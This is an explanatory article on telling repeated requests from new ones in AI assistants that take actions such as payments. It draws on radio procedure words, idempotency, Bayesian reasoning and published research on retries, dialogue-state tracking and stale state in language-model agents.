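# How an AI assistant should tell a repeated request from a new one

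## What a repeated request can mean

An AI assistant that can pay bills, send email or place orders for its user will at some point receive a request that looks just like an earlier one, and will have to decide whether to do the task again. The same problem comes up when the assistant sends an instruction to a bank or a mail server, gets no reply, and has to decide whether to resend it.

Military radio operators use different words to ask for a message again and to ask for an action again. An operator who has missed a message says "say again", which means "Repeat all of your last transmission" in the Combined Communications-Electronics Board's *Communications Instructions Radiotelephone Procedures* (2016), a manual shared by five allied countries. The manual's list of procedure words does not include "repeat", which has a separate meaning in artillery. In the U.S. Marine Corps' *Call for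 Indirect Fire*, a handout for student officers, an observer who has watched a barrage land says "Repeat" to request the same volume of fire again. In one of the handout's examples, a battalion's 18 guns fire four rounds each, 72 in all. An observer who then said "repeat" because they had missed a message would be requesting another 72 rounds.

Radio procedure also requires the sender to label a repeated message. When an operator misses the news that a convoy has arrived and asks for it again, the sender says "I say again" before repeating it, so that nobody records a second convoy. On a bad connection, the sender announces "words twice" and then says every phrase twice.

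People typing to an AI assistant have no such vocabulary. If a user writes "Pay Sara $200" at 10:00 and again at 10:02, the assistant has to decide what to do about the second message.

### Five readings of the second message

The user may have sent a repeated request only once. A phone that loses its signal while sending a message may send it again when the signal returns, so the assistant gets two copies. Engineers call this redelivery, and it happens with radios too. The 2001 edition of the Combined Communications-Electronics Board's radio manual, *Communication Instructions Radiotelephone Procedures*, warned that a data message might go on repeating "ad infinitum" without an automatic acknowledgement from the recipient. In the 2016 edition, an operator can attach a warning that a message may be a second copy, and the warning stays with the message until it reaches its destination, but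 chat messages rarely carry such a warning.

Or the user may have written twice because nothing seemed to happen after the first message. Two minutes is a long time to wait for an answer. In that case, the second message is a follow-up, and the user wants Sara to receive $200 only once.

A third possibility is that the user is complaining. The assistant answered "Done" at 10:01, but Sara is sitting across the table and hasn't received the money. The second message then means something like "no, you haven't". The payment may have failed or gone to a different Sara in the user's contacts.

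Corrections usually change the words, but they don't have to. If the user wrote "make it $150" at 10:01 and then changed their mind, the second "Pay Sara $200" restores the original amount, and Sara should still get one payment. Radio operators say "correction" to announce a change of this kind. Once the other station has confirmed receipt, the operator should also identify which message is wrong, and which part of it. Changed words don't prove that a message is a correction, either. An artillery observer who says "Right 100, repeat" moves the point of impact 100 meters to the right and also asks for the whole volume of fire again. Similarly, "Pay Sara $250" at 10:02 could mean that Sara is due $250 in total, or $450.

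Finally, the user may want a second payment. Sara may have bought two concert tickets at $200 each, and the user remembered the second one two minutes after the first request.

The request is worded the same way in all five cases, so an assistant can't tell them apart from the wording alone.

### Requests, intents, attempts and effects

Counting requests, intents, attempts and effects separately removes much of the confusion. A request is one message from a user asking the assistant to do something. An intent is the result the user wants, and several requests may express the same intent. An attempt is one try by the assistant to achieve that result. An effect is a change in the outside world, such as a charge, a sent email or a filled order.

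Any request that resembles an earlier one is a repeat, whatever the user means by it. A repeat with the same intent as before is a re-ask, and a repeat with a further intent is a new request, even when the words are identical. The user chasing an answer has sent a re-ask, while the user with two concert tickets has sent a new request.

These counts can differ in ordinary circumstances. Suppose the 10:02 message is a re-ask. The assistant tried to pay at 10:00, when the bank's service was down, and again at 10:01, when the payment went through. That makes two requests, one intent, two attempts and one effect. Sara has her $200 and nothing is wrong, but an assistant that went by the number of requests would now pay her again.

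Attempts and effects differ partly because of how an AI assistant acts. Its language model only produces text. Developers give the model descriptions of tools, which are functions it can call. A payment tool, for instance, might have one field for the recipient and another for the amount. To pay Sara 200, the model writes a call that names the payment tool and fills in "Sara" and "200". The harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls and manages its context (the text the model works from), sends that call to the bank's service. When the bank replies, the harness adds the reply to the context, and the model continues, usually by writing a message to the user.

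The model has no direct view of the payment. It receives a success message, an error message, or sometimes nothing because the reply was lost. In one form of retry, the harness resends the same call on its own after a lost reply, so the bank receives two calls even though the model wrote only one.

Radio procedure uses different words for different stages of an order. In the Combined Communications-Electronics Board's manual, "roger" means that a station has received the message, and "wilco" means that it has received the message, understands it and will comply. Neither word means that the station has carried out the order. In the artillery, the fire direction center, which turns the observer's request into settings for the guns, announces "Shot" only when a round has been fired. An assistant's "Sure, I'll pay Sara now" is equivalent to "wilco". If the assistant rereads that sentence two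 minutes later and treats it as confirmation that it paid her, it will report a payment it may not have made.

### How many payments are still owed

Suppose a user asks for one payment at 10:00, does not cancel it, and repeats the request at 10:02. The number of payments the assistant still has to make depends on whether the first payment went through and whether the user meant the second message as a request for another payment.

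| | Same intent | New intent |
|---|---|---|
| First payment went through | 0 | 1 |
| First payment did not go through | 1 | 2 |

Each number is the payments the user intends, which is one or two, minus the payments already made, which is zero or one.

An assistant can cause a duplicate, which is an effect that happens more often than the user intended, or an omission, which is an intended effect that never happens. Mishearing the observer's "say again" as "repeat" would produce a duplicate of 72 rounds. The opposite mistake would produce an omission, because the observer would hear the last message again instead of getting more fire.

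Simple rules get much of the table wrong. If the assistant treats every message as a new order and pays once at 10:02, it makes the right number of payments in two cells. If the first payment went through and the user was only following up on it, this rule produces a duplicate. If the first payment failed and the user wants a second, the rule produces an omission that is easy to miss, because the assistant has understood that the user wants another payment and has made it, but Sara is still $200 short. The opposite rule, to ignore anything that looks like a copy, is right in only one cell. That cell may be the most common in practice, since people do follow up on requests, but in the other three the rule leaves Sara unpaid or underpaid.

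The assistant therefore has to find out both what the user meant and what has already happened, and these need different evidence. The user knows whether the second message was about a second ticket, but may not know whether the bank carried out the first payment. The bank's records can show whether $200 left the account, but not whether the user wanted a second ticket. The assistant needs both answers to know how much to send. If the user says "no, just the one payment", the assistant may still need to send $200, or that payment may already have gone through. If the bank's records show a completed payment, the assistant still doesn't know whether the user wants another.

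An artillery observer who says "repeat" has already seen the first rounds land, and the word clearly asks for more. The user with the payment app often can't see whether the first request went through and has no equally clear way to ask for another.

Redelivery, chasing and the restored $200 all belong in the left-hand column of the table, and the second concert ticket belongs in the right. The complaint is harder to place because, if the money went to the wrong Sara, the bank did make a payment, but not the one the user intended. The payment to the right Sara is still owed, and the $200 sent to the wrong one also has to be recovered, which the table doesn't cover. A payment still on its way belongs in neither row until the bank finishes processing it. If an assistant treats that payment as failed and pays again, both payments may arrive.

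An assistant may need to work out what has already happened even when the user has sent only one message. Suppose it crashes just after sending a payment call, restarts, and finds a note that it was about to pay Sara. The user wants one payment, so only the left-hand column applies, and the assistant should pay again only if the bank didn't process the first call.

### Actions that are safe to repeat

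The assistant can skip most of this when an action is idempotent, meaning that doing it several times leaves the same result as doing it once. "Set the volume to 5" is an example. In all four cells of the table, the assistant can set the volume to 5 again and the result will be right, whether or not the first command worked and whether or not the user was chasing it.

Repeating an idempotent command has no further effect if nothing has changed in between, but it can undo changes that other people have made since. Suppose the speaker carries out a command to set the volume to 5, somebody then turns it up to 8, and a delayed second copy of the command arrives. The volume drops back to 5, which nobody wanted.

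"Turn the volume up" is not idempotent: from 4, one step gives 5 and two steps give 6. People say it twice either because they want two steps or because the speaker seemed to miss the first request. If the assistant knows that the volume is at 4, it can send the speaker "set the volume to 5" instead of "one step up", so that the harness can retry the command without raising the volume further. This doesn't help when the user says "turn the volume up" again, since they might want 5 or 6.

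"Next song" works the same way, except that the mistake is a little harder to undo. If the player lags and the user repeats the command, the second skip may pass over a song the user wanted to hear. The mistake is serious with payments. If an account holds $1,000, one $200 payment to Sara leaves $800, and a second leaves $600. Sending the call again is safe only if something else prevents the second payment, such as an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service carry out a call at most once.

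Repeating an action can be harmless and still be the wrong response to a repeated request. A user who says "Tell me a joke", gets one, and then asks again in the same words nearly always wants a different joke, though a user who missed the punchline may want to hear the same one again.

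## Judging from wording, timing and the earlier result

The same words can be a repeated request or a new one, so an assistant has to consider how long the user waited, what answer they had seen by then, and whether the second message contains a word such as "another". Most research on this is about voice assistants, whose users often repeat themselves because the speech recognizer got a word wrong.

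### Similar words and different intents

Similar wording is an obvious clue that a request is a repeat, but similarity misleads in both directions. Someone who asks "How tall is George Clooney?" and then "How old is George Clooney?" wants a different fact, though only one word has changed. Another user asked for directions to Chiapparelli's, an Italian restaurant, and the speech recognizer transcribed the request as "Navigate to chaparral ease". The user tried again with the name and the neighborhood, which came out as "Chipper rally's Little Italy Baltimore". The two transcripts share no words, but the user wanted the same restaurant both times. Both examples come from Levitan and Elson's *Detecting Retries of Voice Search Queries* (2014), an early attempt to tell retries from new requests automatically.

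Wording is an unreliable sign of a repeated request even when the user types, which avoids speech recognition errors. "Turn on Wi-Fi" and "Turn off Wi-Fi" differ by one word but are opposite requests. "She's still waiting for her money" shares no words with "Pay Sara $200", but it may well be a repeat of that request.

Levitan and Elson took pairs of consecutive spoken queries from the logs of Google's voice search and labeled 982 of them by hand. For each pair they asked whether the user wanted the same response both times. If not, the label was "no retry". If so, they asked whether the recognizer had transcribed the earlier query correctly. When it had, they used the labels "search retry" and "other", the latter for cases such as a user who wants reminding of an answer. When it hadn't, they called the later query a "repetition" if the user had said the same words and a "rephrase" if the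 words had changed. Only repetitions and rephrases counted as retries. (This isn't the "retry" of a harness that resends a call.)

They then trained a simple statistical model, a logistic regression, to tell retries from everything else, using three groups of clues:

- Similarity covered how many letters, sounds and words the two transcripts shared.
- Correctness covered signs that the recognizer had got the earlier query right: its own confidence score, whether the user clicked on a result, how soon the next query came, and whether the user spoke more slowly the second time.
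- Recognizability covered how hard each query was to transcribe, judged from things like its length and how common its wording was.

The model reached 81% accuracy with all three groups of features. Always answering "not a retry" would have scored 62.4%. Similarity alone gave 72% and correctness alone gave 73%, so the outcome of the earlier query was at least as useful for identifying a retry as its similarity to the later one.

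The model recognized only 16.5% of rephrased retries. This rose to 25.6% when Levitan and Elson removed the similarity clues. A user who changes the words to get around a mistake produces two requests that look unrelated, so the similarity clues pushed the model toward the wrong answer.

The 81% figure also covers a narrower question than the one about Sara. Suppose the assistant reads "Pay Sara $200" correctly at 10:00, and the user sends it again at 10:02 to chase the payment. Under these labels, the second message isn't a retry, because the assistant didn't misread the first. This user would be in the same class as one who has bought a second concert ticket.

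### What the user saw in between

If the assistant has already given a good answer, a similar message is more likely to be a new request. In *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants*, Sano, Kaji and Sassano (2017) drew 1,000 pairs of similar but not identical messages, sent at most 30 minutes apart, from the logs of a Japanese assistant. One of the assistant's developers then worked out what, if anything, had gone wrong before the later message. In 38.7% of the pairs, the assistant had correctly done what the user asked, and the user then wanted something closely related, such as turning the Wi-Fi off after turning it on, or a slightly different image search. Speech recognition errors accounted for 31.7% of the pairs, and misunderstandings of correctly transcribed words for another 17.3%.

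How a user changes the wording gives some indication of whether a request is repeated or new. Sano and colleagues found that users had dropped words in only 7.2% of the pairs that followed a correct answer, against 19.8% of those that followed a misunderstanding. Users had added words about equally often in both cases, at 27.1% and 27.9%. The researchers excluded identical pairs because they assumed these weren't reformulations, so their figures don't cover a user who types "Pay Sara $200" twice.

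People also seem more likely to repeat a request after silence or a wrong answer than after a plain refusal. Those who learned that the assistant couldn't do something mostly gave up. Unsupported actions made up just 1.4% of the errors behind these pairs, compared with 14% of all of an assistant's errors in an earlier count by Ruhi Sarikaya, which Sano and colleagues quote.

Later systems use the whole conversation instead of comparing two messages. In *Contextual Rephrase Detection for Reducing Friction in Dialogue Systems* (2021), by Wang, Gupta and colleagues, a user tells Amazon's Alexa "Open the blinds", then "Open the blind", and each time Alexa says it can't find the device. "Open the right blind" finally works. In another conversation, the user asks how far away Twin Lakes, Iowa, is, gets no answer, and then asks about Fort Dodge and Storm Lake. In both conversations the user follows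 a failed request with similarly worded ones, but the questions about Fort Dodge and Storm Lake are new. So a request that follows a failed answer isn't necessarily a repeat.

Wang and colleagues trained a language model to find the later message, if any, in which the user successfully rephrased an earlier one. On conversations that people had labeled, it found the exact message about 28 percentage points more often than the best system that compared messages in pairs. Every conversation in that set contained a rephrase that an older Amazon model had missed, so the set tests whether a system can find rephrases but not whether it treats new requests as new. On a larger, machine-labeled set of conversations with and without rephrases, the gain was about 6 points.

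Timing contributed much less. When Wang and colleagues withheld the time gaps from their model, its score fell by about 1.5 points. But every message in their data came within a minute of the one before, so timing could not help the model much. Levitan and Elson's data had no such limit, and in it a message that came after a long gap was less likely to be a retry.

The time between two matching requests is more informative when the assistant compares it with how long the task should take. Two minutes is short for a bank transfer that takes two days. A user who writes "Pay Sara $200" again on the third day may be following up on the first transfer, while one who writes it on the first of every month is probably paying rent. If an identical copy arrives within half a second, the user's phone most likely resent it, because a person couldn't retype the message that quickly.

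Much of this evidence is already in the assistant's own logs. *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists signs that an Alexa user is unhappy with an answer. The user may interrupt, abandon the conversation, or start the next message with "no" or "I said". The system may give a stock error message, take a long time to respond, or not respond at all. If the logs show that the assistant's 10:01 reply never reached the user's screen, that is strong evidence that the 10:02 message is a repeated request, even before the assistant analyzes the message.

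None of these clues is conclusive when a user narrows down a request step by step. Somebody looking for a restaurant may ask for Italian places, then cheap ones, then cheap ones nearby, and be happy with every answer. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023) describes a conversation-rating model that had trouble telling this from a frustrated user rewording a failed request, because it had learned that similar messages in a row usually mean the conversation is going badly.

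### "Again", "another" and "I said"

Sometimes a single word shows what the user means. Linguists say words like "again" carry a presupposition, which is something the speaker takes for granted. In "Pay Sara again", the presupposition is that somebody has paid Sara before, and the user is ordinarily asking for a second payment.

In a question, "again" usually marks a repeated request. Someone who asks "What is your name again?" wants to be reminded of the name. According to Sauerland and Yatsushiro (2017), in *Remind-Me Presuppositions and Speech-Act Decomposition*, the word signals that the answer was already shared knowledge. They explain that asking a question is roughly telling someone to make the answer known, and "again" applies to the making known. Truckenbrodt (2019), in *On remind-me presuppositions and embedded question acts*, accepts that account. "What's my balance again?" is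 therefore a repeated request, while "Pay Sara $200 again" most naturally asks for a new payment.

A fixed list of such words won't carry over to other languages. Japanese has a particle, *kke*, for asking to be reminded. French speakers use *déjà* for the same purpose, and Hénot-Mortier (2026) points out in *Oh shoot here we go again* that *déjà* doesn't mean "again".

*Different again*, by Patel-Grosz and Beck, distinguishes a use of "again" that repeats an activity from one that restores an earlier state, which need not involve repeating anything. Someone who has never seen anybody open a window can still say "Open the window again", as long as it was open before. The difference matters for requests that involve amounts. A user who writes "Get my travel card back up to $50 again" wants a particular balance, so the right top-up depends on the card's current balance, not on what the assistant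 added last time.

"Again" also suggests what the user believes about the earlier result, and the user may be wrong. If the user says "Pay Sara again" but the bank has no record of a payment to her, the user may believe the first payment went through and want a second, in which case Sara is owed two payments. The user may instead have seen an error and mean "try again", in which case she is owed one.

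"Another" is a stronger sign of a new request, because "another $200" normally means $200 on top of an earlier $200. But a person who says "get me another taxi" because the first one never came wants to ride in only one. "Also" is a weaker sign. In "Pay Tom $50, and also pay Sara $200", it links Sara's payment to Tom's and doesn't show whether the user remembers already asking for Sara's.

The absence of these words is also evidence, because English speakers tend to mark a second instance of something. "He missed the train on Monday, and on Tuesday he missed it" sounds odd without "again" or "too". A user who wants a second payment therefore has some reason to write "another $200" or "again", so a bare "Pay Sara $200" is evidence of a repeated request. The evidence is weak, because people drop words when they type to a machine.

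The words "I said" refer directly to an earlier message. Conversation analysts use the term "repair" for the ways people fix trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding, and a common one is to repeat the troublesome words. In an example from *User-Initiated Repetition-Based Recovery in Multi-Utterance Dialogue Systems* (Nguyen, Renkens and colleagues, 2021), a user says "Call Uncle LeVar", the speech recognizer transcribes this as "Call Uncle of R", and the user responds with "No, I said Uncle LeVar". The second message alone doesn't tell the assistant to call anyone. The system that Nguyen and colleagues built at Apple therefore puts the name from the second message into the first, producing a single corrected request.

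### How often people repeat themselves

The value of a clue depends on how common repeated requests are. Nguyen and colleagues had people review about 9,300 follow-up messages to a voice assistant, and only 450 (4.8%) corrected something the recognizer had got wrong. Because most messages needed no correction, even a low false-alarm rate led to many needless rewrites. The more conservative of their two neural networks rewrote 2.15% of the messages that needed no correction, or about 190. A simple rule-based system, at the setting where it fixed the most errors, rewrote 48.88% of them, or about 4,300.

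Chat users return to their earlier requests far more often. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations.

| Type of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| Initial request | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Re-attempt with feedback | 26.51% |
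| Re-attempt without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise or thanks | 1.25% |

About 43% of messages after the opening one are re-attempts. Most add something, such as a complaint or an extra instruction. One user asked for a 2,000-word essay, then wrote "i said 2000 + word". The user hadn't said "2000+" the first time, so even someone who writes "I said" may not be repeating the earlier request accurately.

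The 4.77% is the share of messages in which people sent the same thing again, and it doesn't separate people who wanted the same thing done over from people who wanted something new. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4o two user messages at a time, without the answer in between. Their instructions included an example of a user asking for a short poem about the ocean twice in the same words, labelled "re-attempt without feedback". A verbatim repeat therefore counts as a re-attempt even if the user liked the poem and wanted a second one. GPT-4o gave the same label to a user who had received 20 ideas for summer-camp themes, then 20 more, and then wrote "give me 20 more", which was plainly a new request for 20 further ideas.

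People don't fully agree on such labels either. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a similar collection from a website where people compare chatbots. They marked whether the user in each follow-up was reacting to the previous answer and, if so, whether the user was praising it, rephrasing the request, pointing out an error with or without a correction, or asking for more detail. Two of them independently labeled about half the conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 for the detailed categories. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. These scores show decent agreement, but the two still labeled a fair number of messages differently.

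GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did much worse on the same conversations. It found 35.9% of the messages with feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained any. Its overall accuracy on the yes-or-no question was 41.6%. A program that always answered "yes" would have been more accurate, because most of the follow-ups did contain feedback. Models have improved a lot since, and better ones can close the gap with human readers. But where the readers themselves disagree, there is no agreed answer for a model to match.

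### A written rule for "the same intent"

A company can reduce that disagreement by writing down what counts as a repeat. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, do this for customer support, where a chatbot should hand over to a human once a user has raised the same unresolved intent three times. Under their rule, a message counts if it repeats the request, rewords it, or complains that the problem is still there. It doesn't count if it adds a constraint, asks a separate question, or gives information that changes the situation.

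One of the programs that their method generated treats a repeated request as the same request even when the user adds urgency or personal reasons, or refuses to answer the chatbot's question and asks again. It also ignores users' own claims about how many times they have asked.

The rule works well on some versions of the 10:02 message and less well on others:

| Message at 10:02 | Counts as a repeat under the rule? | Payments the user wants in total |
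|---|---|---|
| "Pay Sara $200, she needs it tonight" | Yes, it only adds urgency | Probably 1 |
| "Pay Sara $200 for the second ticket" | No, it adds information | 2 |
| "Make Sara's payment $250 instead" | No, it adds a constraint | 1 |
| "Pay Sara $200" | Yes, it is verbatim | 1 or 2 |

Paying both amounts would be a mistake, even though the request for $250 isn't a repeat. The last message counts as a repeat because of its wording, but wording doesn't help the user with two concert tickets. Someone also has to check whether the first payment went through before applying the rule, because it covers only unresolved intents.

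Mazza and Levi give a harder case. A customer asks for a refund on a blender that hasn't arrived. The chatbot suggests checking the tracking page, and the customer replies that it shows the blender was delivered and signed for, but that they never got it and still want the refund. After asking everyone at the address, they request the refund again. The official answer is that the customer did not raise the same intent three times. The tracking result turned a lost parcel into a disputed delivery, so the message reporting it doesn't count. The generated program counted all three requests because the customer's basic need hadn't changed.

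The official answer is reasonable for deciding when to call in a human, since the chatbot has learned something and could still make progress. But it would be a bad rule for paying refunds. The customer bought one blender and wants one refund, so all three messages express the same intent, and an assistant that treated the disputed delivery as a new request could refund the blender twice. An assistant needs separate rules for judging whether the conversation has moved forward and whether the user wants another action taken.

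Language models can follow the support rule quite accurately when someone splits it into narrower questions. Mazza and Levi used 286 test conversations, about half of which the chatbot had handled correctly. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash judged 69% of them correctly when it read the whole rule at once with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. It reached 95% when a program asked it narrower questions and combined the answers in code. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 89% after reasoning at length about the whole rule. These scores cover the whole task, including judging whether the chatbot's last reply handed the user over, so they don't separately measure how well the models identified repeats.

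### Putting the clues together

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine clues that point in different directions. It starts with the odds of a re-ask before looking at the evidence, and multiplies them by how much more common the evidence is among re-asks than among new requests:

odds after = odds before × (share of re-asks with this evidence ÷ share of new requests with it)

Suppose that 80% of payment requests repeated within a few minutes are re-asks and 20% are new. The figures in this example are invented. The odds that the second "Pay Sara $200" is a re-ask then start at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1.

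Now suppose the assistant's "Done" had appeared on the user's screen at 10:01. Suppose also that users have seen such a confirmation before 10% of re-asks, since few people ask again about a payment they have just seen confirmed, and before 60% of new requests. The odds of a re-ask become 4 × (10 ÷ 60), or about 0.67. The probability of a re-ask falls from 80% to 40%, making it slightly less likely than a new request.

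The message also has no word like "another" or "second" in it. If 99% of re-asks lack such a word and 33% of new requests do, the odds triple to 2, and the probability of a re-ask is 67%. The same calculation for the other combinations gives:

| Probability of a re-ask | No "another" in the message | "Another" in the message |
|---|---|---|
| User had seen "Done" | 67% | 1% |
| User had not seen "Done" | 96% | 12% |

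With the same bare text and the same two-minute gap, the probability is 67% or 96%, depending on whether a one-word reply appeared on the screen.

Multiplying like this assumes that the clues are independent within each group, and here they probably aren't. A user who has just seen "Done" and wants a second payment knows that the first one went through, and so has more reason than usual to write "another". If only 20% of such users left the word out, instead of 33%, its absence would be stronger evidence of a repeat, and the 67% would rise to 77%.

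The starting odds matter just as much. If someone regularly buys several tickets at the same price, an assistant might start at even odds instead of 4 to 1. After "Done" and a bare message, the probability of a re-ask would then be 33%, so a new request would be the better guess. How sure the assistant has to be before it acts depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

To replace the invented figures with real ones, a company would need to find out what its users meant. It could ask a sample of them after they repeated a payment request, or count how often users later reversed one of the payments. Counting identical messages in its logs wouldn't be enough, for the same reason that the WildChat figures aren't.

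## Keeping a record of what was asked and what was done

To tell a repeated request from a new one, an assistant needs to know what the user asked for earlier and what it did in response. Researchers have worked for decades on recording what users want, but they paid less attention to recording what the assistant has done until assistants began acting on their own.

### One frame that each message overwrites

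Before large language models, an assistant that booked things usually worked by filling in a form. A restaurant assistant's form might have slots for the restaurant, day, time and number of people, each holding a value such as "Friday". Researchers call the filled-in form a frame. Dialogue-state tracking means updating the frame after every message.

Suppose a user writes "Book a table for two at Rosa's on Friday at 7", and the assistant makes the booking. An hour later the user writes "Book a table for two at Rosa's on Saturday at 7". The tracker replaces "Friday" with "Saturday" and keeps the party size, restaurant and time the same.

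| What the user means | Frame after the second message | Bookings the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| Move the dinner | Rosa's, Saturday, 7 pm, 2 people | Saturday |
| Eat there twice | Rosa's, Saturday, 7 pm, 2 people | Friday and Saturday |

The frame is the same in both cases, so the assistant can't tell from it whether to cancel the Friday booking, or even that there was one.

When a user repeats a request word for word, the frame looks as if they had asked once. For example, when the second "Pay Sara $200" arrives, the tracker replaces "Sara" with "Sara" and "$200" with "$200".

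### Several frames at once

An obvious fix is to keep the old frame and start a new one. El Asri, Schulz and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Frames* by collecting 1,369 text conversations about booking a vacation. One person played the customer, and another played the assistant, who searched a database of flight and hotel packages.

In one conversation, a customer considers the Regal Resort in Mannheim and then also asks about Santos. The dates for the Santos hotel don't work, so the assistant suggests going back to the Regal, and the customer replies "yeah. I will book it". A system that had overwritten Mannheim with Santos could book the wrong hotel.

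El Asri and colleagues start a new frame whenever the customer changes a value or the assistant makes an offer. The active frame is the one under discussion, and only the customer can switch to another. Conversations averaged 6.71 frames.

*A Frame Tracking Model for Memory-Enhanced Dialogue Systems* (Schulz, Zumer and colleagues, 2017) reports that the active frame changed in 36% of the customers' messages. In 44% of those changes, the customer replaced a value, which a single frame could have handled. In the other 56%, the customer moved to a frame that already existed. Most of these moves, 1,315 of 2,102, were responses to an offer the assistant had just made. The other 787, about a fifth of all the changes, went further back.

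With several frames, the record keeps the Friday dinner when the user asks for Saturday. But the second frame doesn't show whether Saturday replaces Friday or is in addition to it. A verbatim repeat doesn't create a new frame, because a customer creates one only by changing a value. The user who wants to pay Sara for two concert tickets would still have a single frame. This didn't matter in the vacation conversations, where most frames were options the customer was comparing.

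### Matching a message to the right frame

El Asri and colleagues wrote simple rules for this task, such as starting a new frame when a value conflicts with the current one. The rules did poorly, picking the right frame 24% of the time, compared with 18% for random guessing.

Schulz and colleagues then trained a neural network. Its inputs were:

- the frames so far, as lists of slots and values
- the text of the customer's new message
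- labels for what the customer was doing, such as giving information or switching frames, and for the slots and values in the message
- how similar the spelling of each value was to the values in each frame
- which frame was active, and which ones were recently created or recently active

For each value in the message, the network scored how well it matched each existing frame and how likely it was to belong to a new one, then turned these scores into probabilities. If a customer says "I'll take the 13 day trip then!", the frame with a 13-day trip should get the highest probability.

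| Accuracy | Network | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning values to frames, overall | 76.4% | 61.3% |
| A new value, and the frame changed | 52.5% | 4.2% |
| A new value, but the frame stayed the same | 93.8% | 74.3% |
| The frame changed without an offer just before | 36.4% | 22.7% |

The network did well on distinctive values, identifying which hotel the customer was talking about 84.6% of the time. It did badly on values that many frames shared, such as the destination city, and it couldn't separate similar offers from the same message. Two $200 payments to Sara are the extreme case because they have the same recipient and amount. To tell them apart, an assistant needs other information, such as which message each request came from.

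The test was also easier than real use, because the network received correct labels for every message and a correct list of earlier frames. A working assistant would have to produce both itself.

### Referring to earlier steps and revising them

*Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis* (Andreas, Bufe and colleagues, 2020) describes a system from a team at Microsoft that records every computation in a conversation. A model translates each message into a short program. Running the program adds its steps and results to a graph, and nothing in the graph is erased. To reuse what is already there, a program can call "refer", which finds an earlier item, or "revise", which makes a changed copy of an earlier computation.

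One of their examples is about a calendar:

1. The user asks, "When is the next retreat?" The program looks for a retreat that starts after the present moment and returns its start time, April 27 at 9 am.
2. The user asks, "What day of the week is that?" The program calls "refer" to find out what "that" means. "Refer" searches back through the graph, favoring recent items, and returns the start time. The answer is Monday.
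3. The user asks, "What about in 2021?" The program calls "revise" and specifies which computation to redo, which part to replace and what to put there. "Revise" copies the weekday question, replaces "after now" with "in 2021" and runs the copy.

The third answer is a weekday, although the user didn't mention weekdays in the message. The first two computations stay in the graph, so the user can return to them.

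The operators also made messages easier to translate. On messages that revised something earlier, the model wrote exactly the right program 56.5% of the time, compared with 47.4% for a version that had to write out the reused steps in full.

Rerunning a booking can cause harm, unlike rerunning a calendar search. In another of the team's examples, the user asks for a reminder to go to the airport at 8 am. The assistant shows a draft, and the user adds LaGuardia as the location. After questions about the weather and the traffic, the user says "Book that please". Because the user added the location before the booking, the assistant only had to change a draft.

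Andreas and colleagues don't say what happens if the user revises an event after the assistant has booked it. Taken literally, "revise" would copy the event, change the time and run the copy, which would leave two events in the calendar. The graph would accurately show both, even though the user wanted only one.

A record has to show whether each action is still a draft, because that affects how the assistant can change it. Meron (2022), in *Simplifying Semantic Annotations of SMCalFlow*, a study of the same team's data, points out that the programs delete an event in two steps, "preflight" and "commit". Before the commit step, the assistant can edit its plan. *Voice Agents* (2026) notes that changing an operation after the assistant has sent it may require a cancellation, a compensating action such as a refund, or help from a person.

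### Language models and outdated requests

Frame trackers and dataflow graphs are now mostly no longer used. A language model can read the whole conversation and write a tool call without filling in a form first. Both dinners at Rosa's remain in the conversation text, but the model has to work out each time which details still apply.

Outdated details can keep influencing a model after the user replaces them. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, gave eight language models conversations in which a user replaces one value with another. They hid the original mention from the model and measured how much its preference between the two values changed. The old value still had an effect after it was replaced, though less than half as strong as when it was current. In a test four turns after a change, four of the eight models depended more on the old mention than on the new one. The eight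 are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the effect may differ in size in those models.

A model can use an outdated fact even when its prompt contains every relevant one. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions along with all the evidence it needed. It got 36 wrong, and AI judges attributed 16 of those errors to a stale or incomplete version of the facts. Those 16 errors are about 5% of the questions, a rate that is tolerable in a chat but high for payments.

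In *Switch-SWE*, Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave seven coding agents the same 200 tasks twice, once without interruption and once mixed with four other unfinished tasks. The agents solved 11.5 percentage points fewer tasks on average when they had to switch, and they sometimes confused one task's requirements with another's. Adding a module that selected the history relevant to the current task and kept a short summary of each task raised the success rate of one agent, OpenCode, by 5.5 to 15.5 points, depending on the model. These summaries serve much the same purpose as the frames of 2017.

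Follow-up requests are also harder than first requests. Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) tested nine models in *ToolTurns* on conversations with an opening request and two follow-ups, and all nine did worse on the follow-ups than on the opening requests. The best model handled 69.6% of individual requests but only 39.8% of whole conversations. That gap is weaker evidence, since three independent requests at 69.6% would all succeed only about 34% of the time.

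### Showing the record and enforcing it

An accurate record helps only if the model uses it. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested this with a purchasing project. A simulated user asked for the steps one at a time, and sometimes asked for a finished step again. The agent's instructions were to do each step once and, if asked for it again, to confirm that it was already done unless the user ordered a redo. A conversation counted as a success only if the agent did every requested step the right number of times.

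These are the results for Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, on projects with ten steps:

| What the agent had | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% |
| The instruction, plus software that blocked wrong actions | 98% | 95% |

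In one conversation, the agent without reasoning noted that the checklist had the step as done, and then did it again anyway.

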